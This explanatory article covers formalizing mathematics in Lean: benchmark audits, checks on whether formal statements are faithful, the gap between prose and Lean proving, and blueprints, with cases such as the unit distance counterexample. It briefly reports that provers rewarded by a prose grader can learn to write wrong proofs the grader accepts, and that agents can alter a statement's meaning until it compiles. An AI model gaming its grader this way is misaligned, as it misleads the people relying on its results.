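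### What audits have found

Provers are compared on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of formal problems, and a bad statement there distorts the scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. A checker looks for a risky pattern, such as a division, and issues a warning if it cannot prove that the divisor is not zero. The checkers issued 4,833 warnings, but this is not an error rate, because many are false alarms and several versions are copies of the same benchmark. In 398 cases, a machine-checkable certificate shows that something is wrong. Half of those cases come from axioms in a single benchmark. Across the whole audit, 79 warnings are counterexamples to the statement.

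Defects in formal statements can raise or lower provers' scores. The audit corrected 20 provably defective statements. Two provers had solved none of them before the correction, and afterward one solved three and the other solved two. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, many formal statements were weaker than the original problems, and correcting them lowered the scores.

Expert auditors can also misjudge a statement. In one of the paper's examples, an exercise about linear maps from a space V, the formal version omits the condition that V has finite dimension. The theorem is still true without this condition, although the paper says it fails. Lean's axiom of choice implies that every subspace of any vector space has a complement, and the exercise asks for a complement of the map's null space. The omission does depart from the text, but it makes the theorem more general.

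*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) audited the proofs that some provers had released for such benchmarks. All 635 proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover passed a check of their axioms, if trusting Lean's compiler is allowed. But an automatic score of how closely the formal statements match the prose marked 15.2% of the statements in one DeepSeek set as mismatched. The score measures text similarity, so it is a crude way to judge any one theorem, but the overall rate is close to one that experts had found by hand. For a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, the "released proofs" for the same benchmark were only the problem statements, each with a `sorry` where the proof should be.

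Zhang and colleagues had eight AI systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, both graded it at least 9 out of 10. Both judges were also among the eight systems tested. On a random sample of 59 cases, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 91.5% of the time. The best system was an agent, built on GPT-5.2, that could search Mathlib and try its code in Lean. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements but counted as faithful for only 57.7%. Human reviewers checked all the rejected translations and confirmed that real errors accounted for most of this gap, 23.8 of 29.5 percentage points.

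Lean's error messages contributed to the gap. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges rejected nine of them. When it could test its code in Lean and repair it, 203 compiled and the judges rejected 76. The feedback helped overall, since faithful translations rose from 45 to 127, but a system that keeps changing a statement until it compiles can also change its meaning. With feedback, 82.9% of runs that took one or two steps ended in a faithful translation, compared with 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24, so a long repair history is a good reason to read the result closely.

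Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, as the only judge, accepted about 83% of the statements written by GPT-6 Astra and about the same share of those by Claude Opus 5.5, with neither model using tools. A review by two other AI runs, one of them by Claude Opus 5.5 itself, found translation errors in only 4 of the 54 rejections. Most of the rest were due to the judge's mistakes or flawed textbook statements. As translations improve, a larger share of a judge's rejections will be wrong, even if the judge is as accurate as before. Suppose a judge misjudges 10% of good translations and 10% of bad ones. If 300 out of 1,000 are bad, it rejects 270 bad ones and 70 good ones. If only 10 are bad, it rejects 9 bad ones and 99 good ones, so more than 90% of its rejections are wrong. Reviewers who learn to ignore the rejections will then miss the 9 bad translations.

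For a paper with many theorems, a reviewer also has to find out which ones the code covers. Venturim and colleagues built LeanTrail, a tool that uses a language model to compare each result in a paper with the most similar Lean statements. A separate program checks whether the proofs are complete, so the model cannot mark an unproved result as proved. On 98 items from three projects, the tool assigned the right status to about 92%. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, 17.9% of the results that the tool reported as fully formalized were not. With GPT-6 Sol, there were no such errors, but the tool recognized only about half of the results that were fully formalized. These rates are rough because only seven items in the sample were fully formalized. Venturim and colleagues advise having a person confirm each result before relying on it.

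### A procedure for reviewing a statement

Ideally, a person writes the formal statement, or at least approves it, before the prover starts work. The prover then receives a fixed file and can't adjust the theorem to fit the proof it has found, and tools such as comparator can check its output against that file. A well-known problem may already have a public formal statement. *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of such statements listed in Lean's package index, Reservoir, requires a link to the source of each conjecture and invites corrections. A person can still make mistakes when writing the statement. One of the most common is mistyping a name, which Lean can silently treat as a new variable. The setting `autoImplicit false` turns this into an error.

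The statement should use Mathlib's reviewed definitions wherever they exist. ProofNet first defined "perfect set" by hand because Mathlib had no definition of it at the time, and a later version uses Mathlib's. A sound definition can still be wrong for the purpose, as the matrix example shows, so the reviewer has to know how Mathlib handles an empty set or an inverse that doesn't exist.

Next, ask the prover to prove the opposite. For the first version of `Fermat` one line is enough:

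```lean
example : ¬ Fermat := fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

The line assumes the statement, under the name `h`, applies it to 0, 0, 0 and 3, and arrives at a contradiction. The prover should also try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone, which would have exposed the problem about periods. These attempts can find statements that are false or empty, but not true statements that are too weak, such as the one about 129. Failing to find a contradiction also doesn't show that the statement is correct. A suspiciously easy proof is a better sign that a statement is too weak. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that Harmonic's system Aristotle solved Problem 124 from the list of Paul Erdős's open problems because the formal version was weaker than what Erdős had intended, and that nobody had noticed until the trivial proof appeared.

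Testing a statement on specific instances also takes little effort. For a definition, a reviewer can compute a few known values, such as `sumTo 3 = 6`. For a theorem, the reviewer can give an object that satisfies all the hypotheses, which shows that the theorem is not empty, and then check that some near misses fail them. For a sporadic group, the reviewer can compare the number of elements with the published figure. These tests catch gross errors but miss subtle ones. For example, two different simple groups have 20,160 elements each, so comparing sizes would not tell them apart. Similarly, if `sumTo` is redefined as n(n + 1)/2, it passes every test of this kind because its values are all correct, and a reviewer can detect the change only by reading the definition.

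Translating a formal statement back into prose helps a mathematician who doesn't read Lean to check it. A second AI system, which has not seen the original text, describes the formal statement, and the mathematician compares the description with the original. This can reveal a missing condition or a constant that depends on the wrong things. Removing comments and telling names first is sensible, since a model that sees the name `Fermat` may describe the famous theorem instead of the code. Bastounis and colleagues object that the new translation can also be unfaithful, so a match is only moderate evidence. Asking a model directly whether a statement contains an error can produce many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were right.

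The check that takes the most work is a second formalization, which another person or system writes from the original text without seeing the first. The prover then has to show in Lean that each version implies the other. Zhang and colleagues had a program attempt this for 183 pairs of translations that their judges had accepted. It succeeded for 113 pairs, including 67 in which the two translations looked quite different. The remaining 70 pairs are undecided, since a failed search does not show that two statements differ.

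Two statements can be proved equivalent even when they mean different things. "There are infinitely many odd numbers" and "there are infinitely many primes" are both true, so each logically implies the other. To prove that the first implies the second, one can ignore the first and just prove that there are infinitely many primes. *SemantEq* (2026) therefore adds an audit of the finished proof, which rejects it unless every part actually relies on the assumed statement.

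Two independent versions can also agree because both reproduce a mistake in the source. One ProverBench problem gives the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. The correct formula is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. Every faithful translation will contain the error, and so will any prose translated back from it. Testing one solution quickly reveals the error. The values x = 0 and y = 1 solve the equation and give u = 1, so x + u√3 equals √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3.

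## What AI loses by having to prove things formally

An AI system that can prove a theorem in prose may be unable to prove it in Lean. The open model GLM-5.1 is an extreme case. *MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 200 problems in mathematical analysis, 100 at undergraduate level and 100 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. In prose, it proved 90 of the undergraduate problems and 75 of the doctoral ones, as graded by another model. In Lean, with 32 attempts at each problem, it proved one undergraduate problem and none of the doctoral ones.

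A verifier who accepts only formal proofs will therefore lose some correct answers. The number lost depends on the model, its tools and the field of mathematics, and it fell quickly for the best models during 2026.

### Why Lean is harder than prose

Language models learn from much more mathematical prose than Lean. *ProofBridge* (2025) points out that theorems in prose paired with complete Lean proofs are especially scarce. Nemotron-3-Nano, a small model whose training included many Lean proofs, did better than GLM-5.1 in the formal half of Pu and colleagues' test. With eight attempts per problem, it solved about 3.6% of the undergraduate problems, while GLM-5.1 solved 0.4%.

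A Lean proof also has to cite each library theorem by its full name and supply its hypotheses in the right form, whereas a mathematician can write "by dominated convergence". In the failures that Pu and colleagues sampled, the most common problems were misused or invented Mathlib names and unfinished proofs. Models also confused the real numbers with the separate type that Mathlib uses for the size of a set, which allows infinity. Mathematicians working on paper don't need to distinguish the number 3 in one type from the number 3 in the other.

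The names in Mathlib also change. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) reports that one prover solved 90% of a set of competition problems with an older version of the library and only 80% with a newer one. The mathematics was the same, but the model had learned the older version.

A model can use up an entire attempt searching for the name of a lemma. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) let models search Mathlib and run Lean code for up to 40 turns per problem. Some models kept searching for lemmas that did not exist. The stronger models tended to start running code early and search only when they found a gap.

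Formal proofs must also include steps that mathematicians skip. One sample problem in Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), the current edition of the same benchmark, is to find a bounded continuous function on the positive numbers that tends to 0 so slowly that no positive power of it has a finite integral. The function 1/log(x + 2) works. The usual one-sentence justification is that any power of the logarithm grows more slowly than x, so any power of the function eventually exceeds a multiple of 1/x, whose integral is infinite. The accepted Lean proof takes 66 lines. It has to establish that log(x + 2) is never zero, that the function is continuous, and that the comparison with 1/x holds with the explicit constant (2p)ᵖ for the p-th power.

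Finally, the library may lack the theory that a proof needs. Another problem in the set concerns the intersection of a variety (the solution set of some polynomial equations) with a hypersurface (the solution set of one more equation). If the hypersurface doesn't contain the variety, each piece of the intersection has exactly one dimension less than the variety. Harmonic's system Aristotle proved this, but it first had to develop about 450 lines of theory about dimension that a textbook author would simply cite.

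Missing libraries can make a capable prover look weak in a whole field. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a system of the same name that they built around Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It solved all 24 of the easier olympiad problems in algebra, combinatorics and number theory that they gave it in Lean, but only one of six in geometry. They attribute this to the difficulty of stating and proving olympiad geometry in Lean without a special framework for it. The same model might do better at geometry in prose.

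### What the kernel gives back

The kernel gives developers of a prover an exact training signal, which prose lacks. ByteDance's system Seed-Prover 1.5 learned by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean accepted and −1 for anything else. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports that the system's success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the average number of tool calls per attempt fell from about 15 to 10. A human or a language model could grade prose proofs instead, but a prover trained that way can also learn to write wrong proofs that the grader accepts.

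Retrying helps more in Lean than in prose. A system that writes a hundred prose proofs of a claim still has to pick one, and may pick badly, whereas in Lean it can deliver any proof the kernel accepts. Retrying has limits, though. In one-shot attempts at the 30 easier problems in Kung and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 4.6% of the time. If each attempt had independently had that chance of success, 128 attempts per problem would have solved nearly all of them. Instead, the model's successes were all on six problems, and repeated attempts at the other 24 failed.

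The kernel also catches errors early. A long paper on differential equations may have five or six largely separate parts that must fit together at the end. Taylor, who works on such papers, uses Lean proofs of finished parts as checkpoints and takes bigger risks in the rest. An AI prover benefits similarly, because it can build on a checked lemma without the risk that an error in it will later invalidate the whole argument.

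### Three ways to search for a formal proof

The most direct method is to search in Lean itself. The prover proposes a command, Lean reports what remains to be proved, and the prover proposes the next one. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof works this way. Other systems write a whole proof at once and submit it. Direct search needs no prose proof, so it can't inherit a mistake from one. But it makes little use of models' existing ability to reason in prose, and it can be extremely slow. According to *Seed-Prover 1.5*, AlphaProof solved 56% of PutnamBench, a collection of problems from the main North American undergraduate math competition, using about 500 days of computing per problem on one of Google's AI chips.

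A second method is to write the proof in prose and then translate it. Many models do this unprompted. *FATE* (2025) found that every model whose reasoning was visible worked out a full prose proof before writing any Lean. But if that proof has a gap or uses theory that Mathlib lacks, the translation gets stuck, even when a different proof would have worked. A correct proof may also not be enough. When Kung and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a correct prose proof of each problem, it solved only six of the 30 easier problems in 128 one-shot attempts. Without a supplied proof, it solved 11 in a single attempt with up to 20 rounds of corrections based on Lean's error messages.

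The third method alternates between prose and Lean. *Seed-Prover 1.5* and LEAP differ in detail, but both proceed roughly as follows:

1. A model writes a prose argument that reduces the goal to a few lemmas.
2. A model turns the argument into a Lean sketch, in which each lemma has an exact statement but only a `sorry` for a proof.
3. Lean checks that the goal follows from the lemmas.
4. The prover works on each lemma separately.
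5. If a lemma resists, the system treats it as a new goal and returns to step 1. If it turns out to be false, the system revises the sketch.

A sketch for the theorem about `sumTo` could look like this:

```lean
theorem step (m : Nat) (ih : 2 * sumTo m = m * (m + 1)) :
    2 * sumTo (m + 1) = (m + 1) * (m + 1 + 1) := by sorry

theorem two_mul_sumTo (n : Nat) : 2 * sumTo n = n * (n + 1) := by
  induction n with
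  | zero => rfl
  | succ m ih => exact step m ih
```

Lean accepts the second theorem on the assumption that the first holds, so only `step` remains to be proved. If `step` were false, the prover could find out before working on anything else. *Seed-Prover 1.5* uses a model that works in prose to look for false lemmas first, because that takes less computation than refuting them in Lean.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, even with 128 one-shot attempts at each, but it solved all 12 inside LEAP. LEAP also raised the model's score from 20% to 83.3% on the 30 easier olympiad problems and from 3.3% to 56.7% on 30 harder ones. Part of the gain comes from storing each lemma once and reusing it wherever it comes up. Without this sharing, LEAP solved 73.3% of the easier problems and 40% of the harder ones.

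Alternation can fail to make progress because Lean's kernel can confirm that a goal follows from some lemmas, but not that the lemmas are any easier to prove than the goal. In one failed run, LEAP unfolded a definition, folded it back, and ended up with a lemma identical to the statement it had started from. It repeated this until its budget ran out. LEAP therefore normally has a language model judge whether the proposed lemmas are progress. Without that judge, it failed eight times in a row on the hardest of the Putnam problems. A bad judgement wastes time but can't make the kernel accept a false theorem.

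### From the 2024 Olympiad to the end of 2026

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry performed at silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had to translate the problems into formal languages by hand, and the systems ran for two to three days, according to Google DeepMind (2025). General-purpose models did far worse in Lean. *PutnamBench* (2024) found that GPT-4 could solve only one of its 640 problems.

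At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, some AI systems wrote proofs in prose and others wrote them in Lean. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems in prose, scoring 35 points out of 42. OpenAI's model followed the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the announcement), and Google's kept to the same time limit. Harmonic published Lean proofs for five problems and ByteDance solved four, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. OpenAI had declined an invitation to a Lean version of the contest because it was working on general reasoning in prose, its researcher Noam Brown explained in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces.

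The five-to-five score is weak evidence that the systems are equally capable, because the contest could hardly have separated them. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that five of the problems were easy or of medium difficulty and the sixth was exceptionally hard. Any system with an ability between those levels would have solved five. Lean results also depend on who writes the statements. All five problems outside geometry ask the contestant to determine something, and a Lean statement can either include the answer or leave the prover to find it. In *IMO 2025 problem statements*, Myers (2025) published a shared set of Lean versions before the results came out and argued that systems that did not use a common set would deserve criticism for evading comparison.

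The difference in time was clearer, though it shrank. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that Axiom's prover received the problems of the December 2025 Putnam exam as the contestants did. It had Lean proofs for eight of the 12 when the exam ended and for all 12 some time later. ByteDance's system solved 11 within nine hours. The runtimes that Kung and colleagues collected for all 12 problems total about 65 hours for Numina-Lean-Agent, 45 for Axiom's prover and 14 for LEAP, though the systems used different models and hardware.

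Most models still failed on harder material. In March 2026, Ravi and colleagues published a benchmark of 200 problems from graduate courses and qualifying exams. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, proved 33.5% of them in Lean and took over an hour per problem on average. The next best, Gemini 3 Pro, proved 18.5%.

By 29 October 2026, four systems had solved all 100 problems in the private part of the revised benchmark: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and the specialized AlephProver. Four more models reached 99%. Vals AI warns against comparing these scores with those from earlier versions, so the rise from 33.5% to 100% is not an exact measure of progress. But on the new version, a Gemini model from February solved 26% of the problems and the later Gemini 4 Argon solved 99%. The three Claude models with perfect scores averaged six to eight minutes per problem.

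A low score on this list can reflect missing submissions rather than wrong proofs. DeepSeek V4 scored 16%, although nearly every proof it submitted was right. It usually ran out of turns without submitting anything, despite repeated warnings that few turns were left.

PutnamBench has been solved as well. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 88% of it in December 2025, and in the same month Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025) reported that the company's own system had solved 637 of the 672 problems. Eight months later, *Aleph prover* (2026) reported solving all 672, with an average of six hours and 2,538 Lean runs per problem and a maximum of 37,061 runs. The company also had to correct 28 formal statements that did not match the original problems, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted every correction.

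For problems of this kind, whose definitions Mathlib already has, the best models no longer lose much by answering in Lean. Research is harder to judge because there is no fixed list of problems to score. Taylor says that putting a paper into Lean with AI in February 2026 was far from trivial and produced very poor code. Within a month he and a colleague had done it for two of their papers, and by November more than a dozen mathematicians in his community had verified theirs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that OpenAI published ten research results in August, each with a Lean proof. Less than half of OpenAI's much larger October release had Lean code. In November, by contrast, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out in Lean without a paper.

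Smaller models remain far behind on research code. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) tested seven models with up to about 120 billion parameters inside 27 real Lean projects. The best completed about one proof in four. Modest training on other projects nearly doubled the completion rate of a 27-billion-parameter model, apparently because it learned formalization choices that are common in such projects but can't be found by reading the paper being formalized literally. Someone who has to run the prover on their own hardware should expect a much larger loss than the leading models' scores suggest.

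### How to measure the gap fairly

A fair test would give one model the same problems and computing budget in both languages. It would also need a grader with a known error rate for the prose proofs. None of the comparisons above meets all these conditions.

The study of GLM-5.1 comes close, since it uses the same models and problems throughout. But each model had one attempt in prose and up to 32 in Lean, which favors Lean, and it had to write each Lean proof without being able to test it, which favors prose. GPT-5.5 graded the prose proofs, and Pu and colleagues give no error rate for it. A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let p be the true share of correct proofs, s the chance that the grader accepts a correct proof and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The grader will then accept a share a = ps + (1 − p)f, so

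p = (a − f)/(s − f).

The gap exists, though its size is uncertain. If GPT-5.5 accepted every correct proof and half of the wrong ones, GLM-5.1's scores of 90 and 75 would fall to 80 and 50, still far above its 1 and 0 in Lean. To account for the whole gap on the easier problems, GPT-5.5 would have to accept about nine out of ten wrong proofs.

The same reasoning is less reassuring for the newest models. If a model proves 99% of a problem set in Lean, a grader of prose proofs that errs 3% of the time can't establish whether Lean or prose is harder for the model. Finding the remaining difference would take harder problems and a more accurate grader. Checking final answers can't replace grading proofs, because a model can give an answer without a correct proof. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) reports that only 59.5% of the answers from OpenAI's o3 came with one.

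Kung and colleagues took their prose scores from an earlier study in which human experts graded proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the Lean proofs came from the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the easier olympiad problems, the older model scored 55.2% in prose with one attempt, while the newer one scored 20% in Lean with 128 attempts. The newer model and the extra attempts should both have helped Lean, so the true gap for one-shot proofs was probably wider. Their experiment with supplied prose proofs is cleaner because the model, problems and number of attempts stay the same. In that experiment, the model was given the mathematics but still could not write the Lean.

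The compute budget should cover everything up to one delivered answer, including failed attempts. A Lean prover can then use its thousands of runs, and a prose prover can use the same amount of computation to check and rewrite its argument. Counting a problem as solved because one of 32 prose proofs happened to be right would unfairly favor the prose prover, since the recipient wouldn't know which proof was right.

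Even in a careful test, a model can fail because the library lacks the theory it needs, and the failure can be mistaken for weak reasoning. Ravi and colleagues chose only problems that can be both stated and proved with current Mathlib, and Lean's own public leaderboard for hard formalization problems also favors statements that need little beyond Mathlib's definitions. This is sensible for comparing models, but it leaves out the fields where AI would lose the most by having to prove things formally. *ProofGap* (2026) offers a partial remedy by turning single steps of prose solutions into Lean problems and pairing each with the whole exercise it came from. Every problem has a hidden reference proof that Lean has accepted, so a failure can't be due to missing theory.

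A verifier who asks for a formal proof and gets none can make a similar distinction. The prover should still deliver its prose proof, along with a Lean sketch and a list of the lemmas it could not finish. If those lemmas are textbook theorems that Mathlib lacks, somebody can add them to the library or accept them as stated assumptions for now. If the unfinished lemma is the proof's new idea, the verifier knows to doubt that step.

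## Formalizing part of a large argument with a blueprint

In July 2026 a mathematician sent Buzzard a 12-page counterexample that OpenAI's model Sol had found to a 60-year-old question of the geometer Alexander Grothendieck. Buzzard replied that he was not reading AI-generated mathematics in prose and asked for all of it in Lean. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line file, which he checked in less than five minutes, as he recounts in Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. When a full formal proof takes so little work, there is no reason to accept less. But the same post describes another counterexample whose full Lean proof is 1.2 million lines long. Someone who can't pay for such a proof, or needs an answer sooner, can ask for a formal proof of part of the argument and an exact list of what the rest must establish.

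Mathematicians usually organize this work with a *blueprint*, a detailed proof plan in ordinary prose. It is divided into small linked statements that people or AI systems formalize one at a time. Patrick Massot developed the standard blueprint software in 2020 for a project on turning a sphere inside out.

### How a blueprint works

The blueprint's author writes the argument in LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics, and adds a few commands that connect it to Lean. This is one lemma from an invented blueprint:

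```latex
\begin{lemma}
  \label{large}
  \lean{large}
  \leanok
  For every n ≥ 1000 there is a prime p with n < p ≤ 2n.
\end{lemma}
\begin{proof}
  \leanok
  \uses{prime_product, binomial_bound}
  Suppose that there is no such prime. ...
\end{proof}
```

*Lean blueprints*, the documentation of Massot's software on PyPI, explains the commands. `\lean` gives the name of the matching Lean declaration. `\uses` lists the other entries a statement or proof relies on. `\leanok` records the claim that the formalization is done. It refers to the statement when placed under the lemma and to the proof when placed inside the proof.

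The software uses these marks to draw a *dependency graph*, with one node for each statement and arrows for the dependencies. Colors show the state of each node. A node is *stated* when its statement exists in Lean, and *proved* when Lean also has a proof of it from the statements it uses. It is *fully proved* when every statement it depends on, directly or indirectly, has a proof too. Other colors mark nodes that are ready for someone to work on.

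### A graph with two open leaves

The invented blueprint is for the theorem that, for every n ≥ 1, the numbers from 1 to 2n can be split into pairs whose sums are all prime. For the numbers from 1 to 10, the pairs 3 + 10, 4 + 9, 5 + 8 and 6 + 7 each give 13, and 1 + 2 gives 3. In general, one can choose a prime p between 2n and 4n, pair off the numbers that add up to p, and repeat with the smaller numbers that are left. The hard part is showing that such a prime always exists. Mathlib has a complete proof of this, but suppose it did not.

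| Node | Statement | Uses | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pairs` | The numbers from 1 to 2n split into pairs with prime sums | `top_block`, `prime_between` | Proved |
| `top_block` | If p is odd and 2n < p < 4n, the numbers from p − 2n to 2n split into pairs with sum p | Nothing | Fully proved |
| `prime_between` | For every n ≥ 1 there is a prime p with n < p ≤ 2n | `small`, `large` | Proved |
| `small` | This holds for n < 1,000 | Nothing | Fully proved |
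| `large` | This holds for n ≥ 1,000 | `prime_product`, `binomial_bound` | Proved |
| `prime_product` | The product of the primes up to x is at most 4^x | Nothing yet | Stated |
| `binomial_bound` | For n ≥ 3, 4^n ≤ (2n)^(1 + √(2n)) · A · B, where A is the product of the primes up to 2n/3 and B is the product of the primes p with n < p ≤ 2n | Nothing yet | Stated |

The witness for the node `small` is the list of primes 2, 3, 5, 7, 13, 23, 43, 83, 163, 317, 631, 1259. Each prime is less than twice the one before, so for any n below 1,000, the first listed prime greater than n is at most 2n.

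To prove `large`, suppose no prime p satisfies n < p ≤ 2n. Then B is an empty product, so it equals 1, and `prime_product` gives A ≤ 4^(2n/3). Substituting both into `binomial_bound` gives 4^(n/3) ≤ (2n)^(1 + √(2n)). This inequality is false for every n ≥ 1,000. At n = 1,000, the left side has 201 digits and the right side has 151.

The two nodes without proofs are open *leaves*, since nothing in the graph supports them. The recipient can conclude that `pairs` holds if `prime_product` and `binomial_bound` both hold. This conditional is a complete, checked theorem, so the recipient doesn't have to follow the induction or the estimate for `large`. The recipient still has to decide whether to believe the two open statements. Both have textbook proofs, so a number theorist could check them in an afternoon.

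Sometimes the recipient doesn't need the open leaves. If they need only the numbers up to 998, the prover can deliver that case with no assumptions, because the induction only moves to smaller numbers and `small` provides all the primes required.

### Three ways to leave a step open

Lean offers three ways to use `prime_product` without proving it. The fragment below shows all three, with dots in place of a finished proof. A real file would contain only one.

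```lean
def PrimeProduct : Prop := ∀ x : ℕ, primorial x ≤ 4 ^ x

-- as a named hypothesis
theorem pairs (h₁ : PrimeProduct) (h₂ : BinomialBound) : Pairs := ...

-- with a sorry
theorem prime_product : PrimeProduct := by sorry

-- as a new axiom
axiom prime_product : PrimeProduct
```

If a `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, the line that states `pairs` looks like an unconditional theorem. The command `#print axioms pairs` shows `sorryAx`, but not how many gaps there are or where they are. If a new axiom stands in instead, the command lists `prime_product` by name, which is better, but the theorem line still does not mention it, and every other proof in the project can use the axiom too.

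A named hypothesis makes the assumption part of the theorem's statement. Anyone who reads the statement of `pairs` sees that it depends on `PrimeProduct` and can look up what that means. The axiom list shows only the three standard axioms, so the usual automatic checks work without exceptions. If somebody later proves `PrimeProduct`, they can pass that proof to `pairs` as an argument and get the unconditional theorem without changing the old code.

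Hypotheses are inconvenient during development because every theorem between the leaf and the goal has to include them. A prover can reasonably work with `sorry` and convert whatever is still unproved into named hypotheses before delivery.

### Projects that formalized the doubtful or new part first

In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. He believed the theorem, but the core of the argument was so intricate that he still had doubts. Johan Commelin led the resulting project, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which used a blueprint and formalized the core first. By June 2021 Lean had verified the core, and Scholze said that this covered the whole part he had been unsure about. The rest took another year. Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022) calls the project a public relations win for Lean. The project also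 supports partial formalization, since it settled Scholze's main doubt when half of the theorem had not yet been formalized.

The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa project shows how a blueprint divides labor. In November 2023 Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved that if a set of strings of zeros and ones grows only modestly when one adds its members to each other, a few shifted copies of a subgroup cover it. Tao posted a blueprint within days, and volunteers completed the Lean proof in about three weeks. A volunteer could prove one lemma without understanding the others. The software's documentation still recommends Tao's tour of the project to newcomers. Paulson (2024), in *PlasTeX & blueprint*, recommended the method to the developers of Isabelle and reported Massot's estimate that the part specific to Lean had taken a day.

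According to *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*, Buzzard's project at Imperial College London aimed to prove a conditional theorem by 2029, namely that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from results known in the 1980s. These include Mazur's theorem, which limits how many points of finite order an elliptic curve over the rationals can have. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard (2026) says that he spent the year writing down a detailed proof that a precise list of such theorems implies Fermat's. Imperial College London's *A Blueprint for Fermat's Last Theorem* credits the proof to the number theorist Richard Taylor, who took advice from Buzzard on what would be easy or hard in the proof assistant Lean.

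Anthropic's complete Lean proof went beyond this goal in September 2026, though by an older route. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that the Imperial project is continuing because Buzzard had also promised to add modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a document in which people can explore the modern proof. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize results on sphere packing that another team was already working on. The team found the code so hard to clean up that they threw it away and continued their own work, still with plenty of help from AI. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true doesn't need a readable blueprint, but anyone who hopes to build on the proof should ask for one even when the Lean code is complete.

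### The unit distance counterexample

An instructive recent case began on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among n points in the plane, at most n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs can lie exactly 1 apart, for some constant C. This bound is only slightly more than n. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* proves that for some fixed δ > 0 there are infinitely many n for which n points can have at least n^(1 + δ) such pairs. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a shorter version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

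Buzzard first asked whether there was a Lean proof, and there was none. Six days after the announcement, Michael Freedman, the chief science officer of Logical Intelligence, wrote to him that the company's system had formalized the whole paper. Buzzard and his colleague Thomas Browning looked at the code. Xena reports that it proved that a deep theorem of number theory implies the counterexample, but assumed the theorem itself. The theorem's proof takes more than 100 pages because it needs large parts of class field theory. As recently as 2025, Buzzard had thought that formalizing those parts was a fantasy.

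The company's own account, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026), gives the length as 33,087 lines and splits the assumption into two textbook theorems. OpenAI's construction needs an infinite tower of number fields (number systems that extend the rational numbers), each one inside the next. To a given field and an odd prime p one can attach a group G that is infinite if the tower is. Let d be the smallest number of elements that generate G, and let r measure how many relations between them one needs to describe G. The two assumptions are:

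- The Golod–Shafarevich inequality: if G is finite and has more than one element, then d² < 4r.
- Shafarevich's bound: r ≤ d + c, where c is a number that one can read off from the field.

Together they can imply that a tower is infinite. For p = 3 and a field of degree 3 whose embeddings are all real, c is 2. If d is 6, then r is at most 8, so 4r is at most 32. A finite G would need 4r to be greater than 36, so G is infinite.

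The prover had started with about 30 assumptions. It removed some by reusing theorems from an existing Lean project on prime numbers, which it found without being told about it. Mathematicians then compared the main statement and the remaining assumptions with the originals. In the first version, Buzzard found errors in the statements of the assumptions that the kernel could not have caught, and the prover corrected them in a second run.

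The main statement of a conditional theorem needs the same care. *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, Morrison's benchmark entry for this result, specifies ordinary distance in the plane. Lean's most obvious type for pairs of real numbers uses the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances, which makes the problem trivial. If half of the n points lie on a vertical segment of length 1 and the other half lie on a parallel segment one unit to the right, every point on the left is at distance 1 from every point on the right, which gives n²/4 pairs without any number theory.

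On 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete Lean proof with no assumptions beyond the axioms. Under his guidance, the model Sol had written its 1.2 million lines in three weeks. The conditional proof came a month earlier and was less than 3% as long. The comparison is rough because different systems write Lean at different lengths, but it suggests how much work two well-chosen assumptions can save.

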